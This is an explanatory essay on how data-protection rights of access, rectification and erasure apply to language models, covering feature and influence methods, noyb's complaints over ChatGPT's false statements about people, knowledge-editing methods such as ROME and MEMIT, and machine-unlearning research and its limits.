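Superposition is one reason a neuron rarely corresponds to a single passage or person. A network can represent more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron values. This works as long as only a few of these things are active at the same time.

Suppose two neurons represent three people. Dora is (1, 0), Emil is (−0.5, 0.87) and Fatma is (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are equally far apart. To detect someone, the network multiplies the current neuron values by that person's values and adds the results, which gives 1 for the right person and −0.5 for the other two. If an engineer deletes Dora by switching off the first neuron, her score drops from 1 to 0, but Emil's and Fatma's scores also drop from 1 to about 0.75, because the first neuron helps represent them too.

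A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It is a second network, trained on the internal states of the first. It converts each state *h* into a much longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from that list:

*f* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Vf* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make the following quantity small:

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ × (sum of the features)

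The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, a good autoencoder would have three features, one each for Dora, Emil and Fatma, and an engineer could turn Dora's down without changing the others.

Anthropic trained autoencoders with millions of features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its older models, and could change the model's behaviour by turning features up or down, but it described the set of features as incomplete. The features also depend on the strength of the sparsity penalty used in training. In some experiments, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values have matched fully trained ones on several standard tests. A readable label on a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that feature.

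An autoencoder could help a developer investigate how a model answers questions about a politician who appears in many documents. It is less likely to have a feature for a private person, because a feature for a name that almost never occurs would do little to improve its performance in training. Even if it had a feature for Dora, that feature would describe the model's internal states, not its weights. Turning the feature down while the model runs would change the answers but leave the weights unchanged.

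### From an output back to the training documents

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if a particular record had not been in its training data. Statisticians had used them for decades before Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. For a model trained on *n* records, the formula for removing record *z* is

change in weights ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × ∇*L*(*z*)

The last term, ∇*L*(*z*), lists the slope of the loss on *z* with respect to each weight. *H* is a table of how the slopes of the loss, averaged over all the records, change as the weights change. Multiplying by the inverse of *H* accounts for how strongly the other records hold the weights in place. Multiplying the result by the slopes of any output gives the estimated change in that output.

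For Dora's record, the slopes are −6 for the first weight and −24 for the second. The formula estimates that removing her would change the line from 10 + 16 × years to 13 + 14.2 × years, which would lower the prediction for four years of work from 74 to 69.8. Refitting the line without her lowers it to 60. The formula gives the right direction but less than a third of the drop, because it treats the removal as a small change. Removing Dora is a large change, since she is one of only four employees and has worked the most years. The error is usually much smaller for one record among millions, but the approximation tends to be worst for unusual records, which are also the most likely to be memorised.

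For a large model, *H* is far too big to compute, since a model with a billion weights would need a table with a billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations, such as the one behind the curvature experiment. Eichin and colleagues avoid *H* by following training step by step. They split the change in a passage's loss at each step into a contribution from every training text in the batch, plus two terms for momentum carried over from earlier steps and for the routine shrinking of weights. The contribution of training text *z* to the loss on passage *x* is

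influence of *z* on *x* = −(slopes of the loss on *x*) · (part of the weight update due to *z*)

The slopes are averages along the path of the step, and the dot means multiplying weight by weight and adding up the products. A negative result means that training on *z* made the model better at predicting *x*. The split is exact with the full training history. Eichin and colleagues had only the saved checkpoints, so they simulated one step at each and left out the momentum term.

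They found that the rest of the training data constantly interferes with passages that occur more than five times, so the model retains these only if they are repeated. It interferes little with memorised passages that occur five times or fewer. If this holds for larger models, a rare personal detail that a model does memorise may stay there without being repeated. Huang and colleagues doubt that a model memorises a detail after a single exposure. In their experiments, a model with 6.9 billion weights picked up at most about 12 tokens in a row from a passage it had seen once, and about 5 if the tokens were in random order, though a phone number can be that short.

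Of these methods, influence estimates come closest to the EDPB's comparison of a model with and without one person's data. A developer that has found Dora's pages in its training data could estimate how much they jointly contributed to an answer about her. It would need to have kept the training data, and preferably checkpoints too. The estimate may have large errors.

Simple text matching is faster. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, searches trillions of tokens of training text for long word-for-word matches with a model's answer and shows the documents within seconds. This speed is possible because the institute keeps an index of the data. A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same words from another copy or put together a common phrase by itself. The tool can also miss a document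 that states the same fact in different words.

Matching could still help with an access request. If a chatbot gives out Dora's phone number, a developer with such an index could search for the number and tell her which pages in the training data contain it, even without knowing which weights produce it. She could then ask the owners of those pages to remove the number, which would help keep it out of future training data.

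## Correcting what a model says about a person

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to Austria's data-protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complainant was noyb's founder, Max Schrems, as he confirmed to Fortune (2024). He had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, but OpenAI replied that it could not correct it, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). OpenAI said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but this would also block all other information about him. CPO Magazine reports that a Polish researcher, Lukasz Olejnik, had already complained in August 2023 about a ChatGPT biography full of errors, which OpenAI also refused to correct.

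noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns a far more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but he does have three sons, and the answer named his home town correctly. When he complained, OpenAI sent what noyb (2025) calls a "template-answer". noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to "fine-tune" the model, meaning to train it further, until its results about him are accurate.

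Ireland's Data Protection Commission now has both cases. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows the Austrian complaint still pending in late 2025, with no entry since January of that year. The Norwegian complaint was still pending in late 2026, according to noyb. The Commission's long account of its work on AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026), has sections on transparency, legal basis and the right to object, but none on accuracy or rectification.

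### Three sources of a wrong birth date

Suppose a chatbot says Dora was born in 1985, when she was born in 1990. Perhaps a web page in the training data has the wrong year. The owner of the page can correct it, and the developer can correct its own copy so that the next model does not learn the same mistake. But the existing model was already trained on the false page, so its weights also need changing. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest first removing the influence of the false data and then training the model on the corrected version.

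The training data may instead have the right year while the model gives a wrong one, perhaps somebody else's. The payroll line similarly gives 74 for Dora, who earns 80. Her training record is correct, so she has no complaint about it. The error is in the answer and in the weights that produce it.

Alternatively, the training data may contain no year of birth for Dora, and the model makes up a plausible one. The false claim that Holmen was convicted of murder probably arose this way, since nobody has pointed to a page that reports it. A news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre suggests that a gap in the data may have encouraged the invention. When the information is missing, there is no false record to replace, and the model may invent something different next time. The developer can correct only the model's tendency to invent an answer instead of stating that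 it lacks the information. Deleting true information about Holmen from the training data would not help, and could leave more gaps for the model to fill.

A user can't tell whether a wrong answer came from missing data, a false source or confusion with someone else. noyb assumes that ChatGPT had no date of birth for Schrems, but the other two causes would have produced the same kind of answer. A developer that has kept its training data can at least search it for the wrong date.

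### Probable text or a statement of fact

OpenAI warns in its terms, which noyb quotes in the Norwegian complaint, that because machine learning is probabilistic, outputs may not accurately reflect real people. The company could base a legal defence on this warning, because accuracy under the GDPR depends on the purpose of the processing. If the purpose is to produce plausible text, and the company tells users so, it could argue that a wrong birth date is not an inaccurate record.

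In May 2024 a taskforce of European data-protection authorities accepted part of this argument in a report on ChatGPT. The law firm William Fry reads the taskforce as acknowledging that the data is processed to train the model, not to provide accurate information. But the taskforce expected users to take the answers as fact. It concluded that OpenAI's transparency measures were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*. The report is what ThePrint calls a "common denominator" among national authorities, not a ruling on any complaint.

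noyb's position is simpler. Personal data must be accurate, and a disclaimer does not change that. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, raises an earlier question in October 2026, namely whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data in the first place. The proposed answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Nobody who reads a story about Holmen captaining a spaceship learns anything about him. A town, two children's ages and a prison sentence, given in reply to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", read as a report of real events.

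How a statement is presented seems a better test of its accuracy than how the model produced it. The payroll line's 74 is a reasonable estimate if the company presents it as one. If the company prints 74 on Dora's payslip, it is a false statement about her salary, even though the arithmetic is the same. A chatbot that states its answers about named people as fact is closer to the payslip. noyb's argument is weaker on the remedy, because the accuracy principle requires "every reasonable step", and what is reasonable depends partly on whether anyone can make a correction that works.

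### How ROME changes a fact

Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that a model states a different fact. The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing. It applies their lookup-table picture to one table of weights, *W*, in a middle feed-forward network. The key *k* is the list of numbers that enters the table when the model has just read a person's name, and the value *v* = *Wk* is what comes out. To change Dora's year of birth, an engineer:

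1. runs the model on her name after about 50 short random texts and averages the numbers entering the table, which gives her key *k*\*;
2. searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model complete "Dora was born in" with 1990, while changing its completions of "Dora is a" as little as possible;
3. changes *W* so that her key produces the new value and other keys produce nearly the same values as before.

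The third step is a constrained least-squares problem. If *K* and *V* contain the existing keys and values, the new table *Ŵ* should minimise the error ‖*ŴK* − *V*‖ subject to *Ŵk*\* = *v*\*. The solution is

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The first bracket is the change needed in Dora's value. The rest spreads this change over the weights, using *C* = *KK*ᵀ, a summary of the existing keys that Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text.

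A table with only two weights, say 30 and 50, shows what *C* does. If Dora's key is (1, 0), her value is 30. If Emil's key is (0.6, 0.8), his value is 0.6 × 30 + 0.8 × 50 = 58. If Dora's value should be 40, adding 10 to the first weight would correct it but would also raise Emil's to 64, because their keys overlap. ROME's formula also subtracts 7.5 from the second weight, so the weights become 40 and 42.5. Dora's value is then 40, and Emil's stays at 0.6 × 40 + 0.8 × 42.5 = 58.

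With two keys and two weights, the protection is perfect. A real model has far more facts than one table can keep fully separate, so part of the change reaches other keys. For any other key *k*, the value moves by a fraction α of the change in Dora's value:

α = (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The developer wants α to be close to 0 for Emil and close to 1 whenever someone refers to Dora in a different way.

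ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, edits many facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. In the notation of Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, the change to a table is

Δ*W* = *RK*₁ᵀ (*C* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where *K*₁ lists the keys of all the facts to be changed and *R* lists the changes their values need. This formula finds a compromise between the new facts and the old ones, so it does not guarantee that any single correction takes full effect. A later method, AlphaEdit, removes the part of the update that would act on the keys of existing knowledge.

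In tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the old answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of tests, compared with 78.1% before the edit. But the edited model also made up facts to fit the new one. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. Correcting Dora's profession could likewise lead the model to invent details about her career.

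### Success rates in realistic tests

Tests of editing methods commonly reported success rates of about 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on questions that a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights had answered wrongly. On average, the methods corrected 38.5% of the answers. ROME corrected 58.5% and a form of ordinary further training 61.1%, while GRACE corrected only 1.2%.

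Much of the gap came from two practices in the earlier tests. Testers fed the model each correct word of the answer before it predicted the next, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and the usual test would keep only the first two words and mark them correct. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B finish its answers, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports a wider gap for an editor called MEND, whose success rate after 1,000 edits was 51.5% when judged by probabilities but 1.8% when the model had to write the new answer and leave out the old one.

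Later work has responded to this criticism. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats answers the model writes unaided as a core measure. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) argues that even such tests assess only the text and cannot show whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model. This matters for rectification because a person who asks for a correction wants the false date removed as well as the true one added.

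Repeated edits do much more damage. A chatbot company would receive correction requests one after another, so Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in sequence to three models. The average success rate fell to about 10%, and ROME's fell to 0.1%. Further training had the highest success rate, 40.5%, but the models then kept only about 9% of their answers to unrelated questions. Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with MEMIT, making 100 edits in five batches of 20, and each new batch undid some of the earlier corrections. A developer could therefore correct Dora's year of birth and then lose the correction while handling other people's requests.

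MEMIT works best when the developer makes all the edits together, but even then no method using batches reached 30% for 1,000 edits. Saving up requests would also conflict with the duty to rectify "without undue delay". These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards, so they do not rule out better methods for larger models. But they mean that a developer cannot rely on the 96% in the older papers as evidence that it has complied.

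### Checking the correction

Suppose an edit has worked, and the chatbot now answers that Dora was born in 1990. If someone asks how old she is at the end of 2026, the answer should be 36, but the old birth year would give 41. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on such implied facts. It introduces RippleEdits, a set of questions that test what else changes after an edit. The results include only successful edits and only related questions that the model could answer before the edit, so failures show that the change did not spread properly.

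Average scores for the editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%. On facts that follow logically from the edit, ROME scored 53.8% with one model for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. *SUIT* (2025) reports low scores for newer methods too, with 21% for AlphaEdit and 25.7% for its own method in 100 edits about popular subjects. Both scored zero on questions that reach the edited person through someone else, such as "When was Emil's wife born?" when the edited person is Emil's wife, Dora. Cohen and colleagues had found that ROME scored about 38% on such questions with GPT-2, so editing methods do not always fail them completely.

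A wrong answer about Dora's age may differ from the old one. In a sample of ROME's failures, a LLaMA model repeated the original answer in only 20.5% of cases, gave no real answer in 45%, and produced a different error or unrelated text in 34.5%. The chatbot might therefore say Dora is 52, which matches neither year of birth.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) offers the explanation that an edit spreads to facts that depend on the weights in a similar way, whether or not those facts follow from the edit. It can even make a statement that contradicts the edit more likely, such as one that differs only by the word "not". One response is to edit related facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does this by listing which neighbouring facts should change and which should stay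 the same. If a country has a new president, for example, the first lady changes but the capital does not. For Dora, the developer would list her age among the facts to change and her birthplace among those to keep. But an edit that sets her age at 36 will be wrong after her next birthday, so the model needs to calculate her age from her year of birth.

After ROME corrects Dora's birth year from 1985 to 1990, the model may still name her when someone asks for accountants born in 1985. ROME changes what the model recalls after reading "Dora", and this question doesn't contain her name. Meng and colleagues say that changing a statement and its reverse takes two edits. To correct the reverse, the developer would have to remove Dora from answers about 1985 and add her to answers about 1990, without affecting anyone else born in those years.

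Another language can bring the error back as well. Verma and colleagues edited facts in English in Llama 3.1 8B and asked about them in five languages. With AlphaEdit, on a set of deliberately false facts, the new answer became more probable than the old one at these rates:

| Language of the question | Success |
|---|---|
| English | 97.0% |
| German | 89.6% |
| Hindi | 58.7% |
| Chinese | 57.9% |
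| Urdu | 54.1% |

Even a success here means only that the model ranks the new answer above the old one, not that it would write the new answer. The fraction α helps explain the pattern. A question in German produces a different key from the English one, and α reached about 0.4 at best. For Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08. Verma and colleagues also found that other languages often need a change in a different direction from the English edit, so strengthening that edit would not solve the problem.

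In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) found a similar separation between Chinese and English. After 1,000 edits in Chinese with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B scored 63.2% on the edited facts in Chinese but 19.6% in English. When they made each edit in both languages, it scored 63.2% in Chinese and 72.7% in English. A developer can therefore repeat Dora's correction in every language the chatbot supports, but this multiplies the number of edits, and with it the risk of damage.

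### Supplying a source with the question

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and add the correct fact to the prompt whenever someone asks about the person. Cohen and colleagues tested a simple version that began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. On average across the RippleEdits questions, this beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points with one model and by 29 with another. The model can use a fact in the prompt to work out answers to related questions, whereas an edit changes what it recalls after particular words. But in two of the three sets, GPT-3 correctly answered only about a third of the questions about logically implied facts, partly because it often declined to answer.

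ChatGPT now takes the same approach. It searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). Using an outside source also restores much of what the payroll table offered, because someone can look up the page with Dora's year of birth, correct it, and check that the new year is there. The model can use the same page to answer questions about her age and, in principle, questions in other languages.

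The correction works only when the model is given the source, so it has no effect for anyone who downloads the weights or turns search off. A search can also find a false page as easily as a true one. If the search is about a private person, it may find nothing, and the model may go back to guessing unless the developer has trained it not to. The developer could keep its own file of corrections, but it would then have to store Dora's date of birth to stop the chatbot getting it wrong.

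noyb does not regard web search as a full remedy, because the false information may remain in the model, and the GDPR covers data that a company holds internally as well as data it shows to users. That objection is strong if the model memorised a wrong date from a false page, since the date is still in the weights and may reappear without the source. It is much weaker for an invention. If no record of a murder was ever in the training data, and the chatbot now answers from accurate pages about Holmen, it is hard to say what further piece of false data OpenAI should correct, apart from the saved copy of the original conversation.

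## Erasing a person's data from a trained model

Correcting a date does not necessarily remove the old one from the weights. According to an expert report for the EDPB (2025), erasure requires deleting both the personal data in the training set and their influence on the model. Deleting the data from the training set is ordinary database work once the developer has found the right pages. Removing their influence is called machine unlearning, which means altering the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on those data.

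### Exact unlearning

Because training involves chance, nobody can require an unlearned model to match a retrained one weight for weight. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, compare probabilities instead. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the training data, *F* the records to forget and *U* the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) has the same probability distribution as *A*(*D* without *F*)

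Training followed by unlearning must be just as likely to produce any given model as training without the records in *F*. If *F* is everything relating to one person, training without *F* produces the model that the EDPB's footnote 43 uses for comparison.

Full retraining meets this definition by construction. The developer deletes the records, discards the weights and repeats the training procedure from the start. This is possible only if the developer has kept the rest of the training data.

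Someone also has to decide which records belong in *F*. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants their pictures removed from an image generator. The request might cover only portraits, or also family photographs, or even pictures where the person is in the background. Retraining guarantees only that the records in *F* had no influence, so any of the person's pictures left out of *F* can still affect the model.

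### Retraining one shard at a time

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to get the same guarantee, which they named SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer:

1. splits the training data at random into parts, or shards, with each record in only one of them;
2. trains a separate model on each shard;
3. combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote;
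4. on receiving an erasure request, deletes the record from its shard and retrains that shard's model.

The other models never trained on the record, so they don't need retraining. The developer can save more time by training each model on its shard in slices and storing the weights before each new slice. Retraining then starts from the last weights stored before the model trained on the record. For a single request, this saves up to a third of the work on average.

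With 20 equal shards, one request means retraining on a twentieth of the data. Several requests will usually fall in different shards. A given shard escapes one random request with probability 19/20 and escapes *K* of them with probability (19/20)^*K*, so the average number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − (19/20)^*K*)

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the work of full retraining |
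|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

A hundred requests handled together therefore take almost as much computation as full retraining. Handling them one at a time would take even more, because retraining on a twentieth of the data a hundred times is as much work as five full retrainings. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, sharding no longer saves time beyond about three requests per shard.

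They expected few requests, citing evidence that these would concern about one record in a million. But at that rate, a collection of a billion web pages would still receive a thousand requests, enough to reach every one of 20 shards. One person's request can also affect many shards. If Dora appears on ten pages in randomly chosen shards, her request affects about eight of the 20 shards.

Using more shards would postpone the limit, but each model would then have less data to learn from. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. In another test, starting each shard's model from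 one already trained on public data made the loss much smaller, but the developer cannot then use SISA to erase anyone from that public data. For a language model, the public data includes most of the people in the training data.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee also assumes deletion requests do not depend on what the model has already revealed. In practice they often will, since people complain after a chatbot has recited their phone number. If the people who request deletion are the ones whose details the original models had memorised, then whose data remains reveals something about those models, even after they are discarded. The paper describes a variant with independently drawn shards that still provides a guarantee in this case.

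SISA has to be in place before training begins, which is the greatest obstacle to using it for existing chatbots. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can add it to an already trained model such as Llama 3 405B, and that methods of this kind are very expensive at that scale anyway.

### Approximate unlearning with a guarantee

Approximate unlearning allows the unlearned model to differ somewhat from a retrained one. In its formal version, two numbers limit the difference. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that for every set of possible models *T*

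P(unlearned model is in *T*) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in *T*) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. *T* could be, for example, all models that recite Dora's phone number. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails, and setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. The protection depends heavily on ε. Suppose one in 100 retrained models would recite the number by chance. Ignoring δ, an ε of 0.1 allows this for at most 1.1 in 100 unlearned models, but an ε of 3 allows it for 20 in 100.

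Requiring the unlearned weights to be close to the retrained ones isn't enough, as Guo and colleagues show with a small example. In their model, each record has its own weight, which is zero if the record was not in the training data. If unlearning shrinks Dora's weight from 2 to 0.001, the weights are very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who sees that her weight isn't zero knows her record was in the training data.

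Their own method changes the weights in a single step:

new weights = old weights + *H*⁻¹ × (slopes of the loss on the deleted record)

This resembles the influence formula, except that *H* now describes how the slopes of the total loss on the remaining records change with the weights. For the payroll line, the step changes 10 + 16 × years to exactly 20 + 10 × years, the line fitted without Dora. For most other models it leaves a small error, which might reveal something about the deleted record. Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. They designed the method for linear models. The errors add up with each deletion, so a given amount of randomness can hide them for only a limited number of requests.

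*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) uses almost the same definition for neural networks. The method, noisy fine-tuning, continues training on the remaining data and adds random noise at every step:

new weights = old weights − γ × (clipped slopes + λ × old weights) + noise

Here γ is the learning rate, clipping limits the size of the slopes, and the λ term pulls all weights towards zero. Two models that start from different weights, one trained on Dora's data and one not, become harder to tell apart with every step because the noise hides the difference. The noise can also destroy what the models have learned. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, report that the accuracy of a small image classifier fell from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 steps of ordinary training afterwards did not restore it.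 The total size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so the problem may be worse for language models, which have far more weights.

Dolgova and Stich also explain why a very strong guarantee of this kind can't be achieved with little computation. Suppose noisy fine-tuning made the results from any two starting models indistinguishable, took far fewer steps than retraining, and still produced an accurate model. A developer could then start from random weights and still get an accurate model. This would be retraining from scratch in fewer steps than it requires, which is a contradiction.

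Dolgova and Stich therefore use a weaker guarantee that covers only two starting points, the existing model and the one that retraining would produce. Their method adds noise to one block of weights at a time. In tests on small image collections, it avoided most of the loss of accuracy. But the certificate now holds only if the two starting points are no further apart than the developer assumes, and measuring that distance directly would require the retraining that the method is supposed to avoid. They acknowledge that certified methods still scale poorly to very large models. A certificate also doesn't show that the resulting model is useful, because it only compares that model with a retrained one that has gone through the same noisy procedure, and both could perform badly.

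### Methods for language models

The usual unlearning methods for language models come without a certificate. Most of them continue training in a way that makes a combined quantity small, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write in roughly this form:

λ_f × (forgetting loss) + λ_r × (loss on text to keep) + γ × (distance from the old weights)

The three factors set how much each aim counts. The methods differ mainly in the forgetting loss.

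Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step, so that the text to forget becomes less probable. The loss on a text can grow without limit as its probability approaches zero, so the method keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped reproducing the text. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that models lost much of their general ability after gradient ascent.

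Preference-based methods borrow from the training that teaches chatbots to prefer good answers to bad ones. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, supplies only bad examples, namely the text to forget. Each step goes in the same direction as gradient ascent but has the weight

2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *p*₀^β)

where *p* is the text's current probability, *p*₀ is its probability under the original model, and β sets how quickly the method eases off. At the start *p* equals *p*₀ and the weight is 1. With β = 1, the weight has dropped to about 0.02 by the time the text is a hundred times less probable, so the changes nearly stop. The gentler method also removes less. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the two and found that gradient ascent had the stronger effect on the targeted data.

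Other methods change the model's internal states. A common one trains the model to produce states pointing in a random direction for text about the unwanted subject, and the same states as before for other text. The later layers then receive no usable information when someone asks about Dora. But if the developer changes only a few layers, the rest keep whatever information they held.

Bogen and colleagues do not think methods that make a certain output less likely should be called unlearning. They liken these methods to the training that makes chatbots polite, because the methods are not designed to eliminate the data's influence on the weights.

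### TOFU and MUSE

Researchers judge an unlearned model by comparing it with one retrained without the deleted data, but no such retrained model exists for a large chatbot. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The tester first trains a language model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since no other text mentions these authors, a second model trained only on the remaining pairs shows what perfect forgetting would look like, and training it takes little compute.

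The forget quality score measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the second model, with 1 as the best result. The model utility score measures how well it still answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general. None of the methods in the original study unlearned effectively. In later tests where 5% and 10% of the authors were to be forgotten, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that models unlearned with standard methods gave mostly nonsense answers about those authors. A model never trained on data about an author would produce a fluent guess, so nonsense is a sign that someone has altered the model.

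The same paper's method scored 0.99 when forgetting 1% of the authors. It trains an assistant model to remember only those authors, then subtracts the assistant's scores for each possible next token from the original model's scores. The original model's weights do not change. A method can therefore score almost perfectly on TOFU without removing anything from the weights, although *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

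*MUSE* (2024), short for Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation, tests unlearning on real news articles and books. Three of its tests check whether the model still recites the text it was meant to forget, whether it can answer questions about that text, and whether membership inference can detect that the text was in the training data. The other three check whether the model keeps its other knowledge, and whether it stays usable after large deletions and after several deletions in a row. GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts and was instructed to avoid any that could be answered from common knowledge.

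A membership test score of zero means that the forgotten articles are as unfamiliar to the model as they would be after retraining, and a model can miss zero in either direction. Before unlearning, the model trained on the news articles scores −99.8. A model also misses zero if an erased article is far more unfamiliar to it than any new article, which reveals which article someone wanted erased. In the original MUSE tests, most methods reduced recitation and correct answers to some degree, but nearly all failed the membership test badly, and many harmed the model's other abilities.

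### Whether the information is gone or only hidden

A model that no longer answers a question may still have the answer in its weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested for this by briefly retraining unlearned models on some of the facts that were supposed to have been removed, then asking about other removed facts that nobody could infer from the first group. Suppose a developer has erased a thousand phone numbers from a model, and an attacker who already knows 900 of them retrains the model on those. If the model then gives many of the other 100 correctly, those numbers must still have been in the weights, because the attacker didn't supply them.

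Most of the lost accuracy came back with the methods they tested. They also found that tests may make unlearning look more robust than it is if the model learned the facts in a short additional round of training. TOFU teaches the model facts this way, whereas a chatbot learns most of what it retains about real people in its main training.

Erased information can return even without an attacker. Developers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, and *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that this tends to restore forgotten knowledge. Suppose a weight can lie between 0 and 1.5, and unlearning moves it from 0.52 to 0.54. Storage with 4 bits allows only 16 values, here 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so both numbers round to 0.5 and the change disappears. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the two numbers remain distinct. This fits the paper's experiments,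 in which models stored with 8 bits behaved much like those at full precision.

Storing the unlearned model at low precision brings back information that small changes to the weights had covered up. Low precision does not itself improve a model's memory. When the original model, before any unlearning, was stored with 4 bits, its score on questions about the news articles fell from 63.9 to 54.4. The problem is difficult for developers to avoid because keeping the changes small also preserves the model's other abilities.

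Both tests matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can retrain and compress them freely. A company that keeps its weights private can control these steps, but it would have to repeat its checks each time it trains the model further or stores it in a new format.

Xu and colleagues, who reviewed research up to 25 August 2026, set a demanding standard for claims of removal. A developer has to list the routes by which the information might come out, the attacks it will try and the times at which it will test. The claim fails if any combination of route, attack and time reveals too much, even if the average result is good. They found that testing a model alone cannot show that a person's data is gone from the whole product. A chatbot may also keep Dora's details in its memory of past conversations, in a search index or in a cache, and could still retrieve and use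 them after the developer has erased them from its weights. As of the 2026 results, nobody has made certified removal practical for large language models, so a developer who needs a practical method has to use one without a certificate.

### What erasure can reveal

Even perfect unlearning can harm the person who asked for it. Someone with access to the model before and after the deletion can compare the two versions to learn about the deleted data, as in the attack on the payroll line. *Forget Me Not?*, by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, cites experiments in which membership inference worked better with both versions than with the original model alone. Grasshoff and colleagues cite a more serious result, in which attackers reconstructed the deleted data with high confidence. Exact methods are just as vulnerable as approximate ones, because both definitions of unlearning compare the new model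 with a retrained one, and neither limits what someone can learn by comparing the new model with the old one.

A developer can reduce this risk by handling many erasure requests together, so that a change in the model does not point to one person. The developer can do little about copies of the old weights that people have already downloaded.

Erasing one person's records can also expose somebody else. Suppose the payroll includes a fifth employee, Emil, who has also worked for four years and earns 80. While Dora's record is there, including Emil's brings the line's estimate of his salary only about 2.5 closer to the true figure, because hers already pulls the line upwards. Once the company erases her record, including his brings the estimate 14 closer, so by the counterfactual measure the model now memorises Emil far more strongly. The near-identical notices about stock options scored low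 on this measure, but if a developer deleted all copies but one, the remaining copy would score higher for the same reason.

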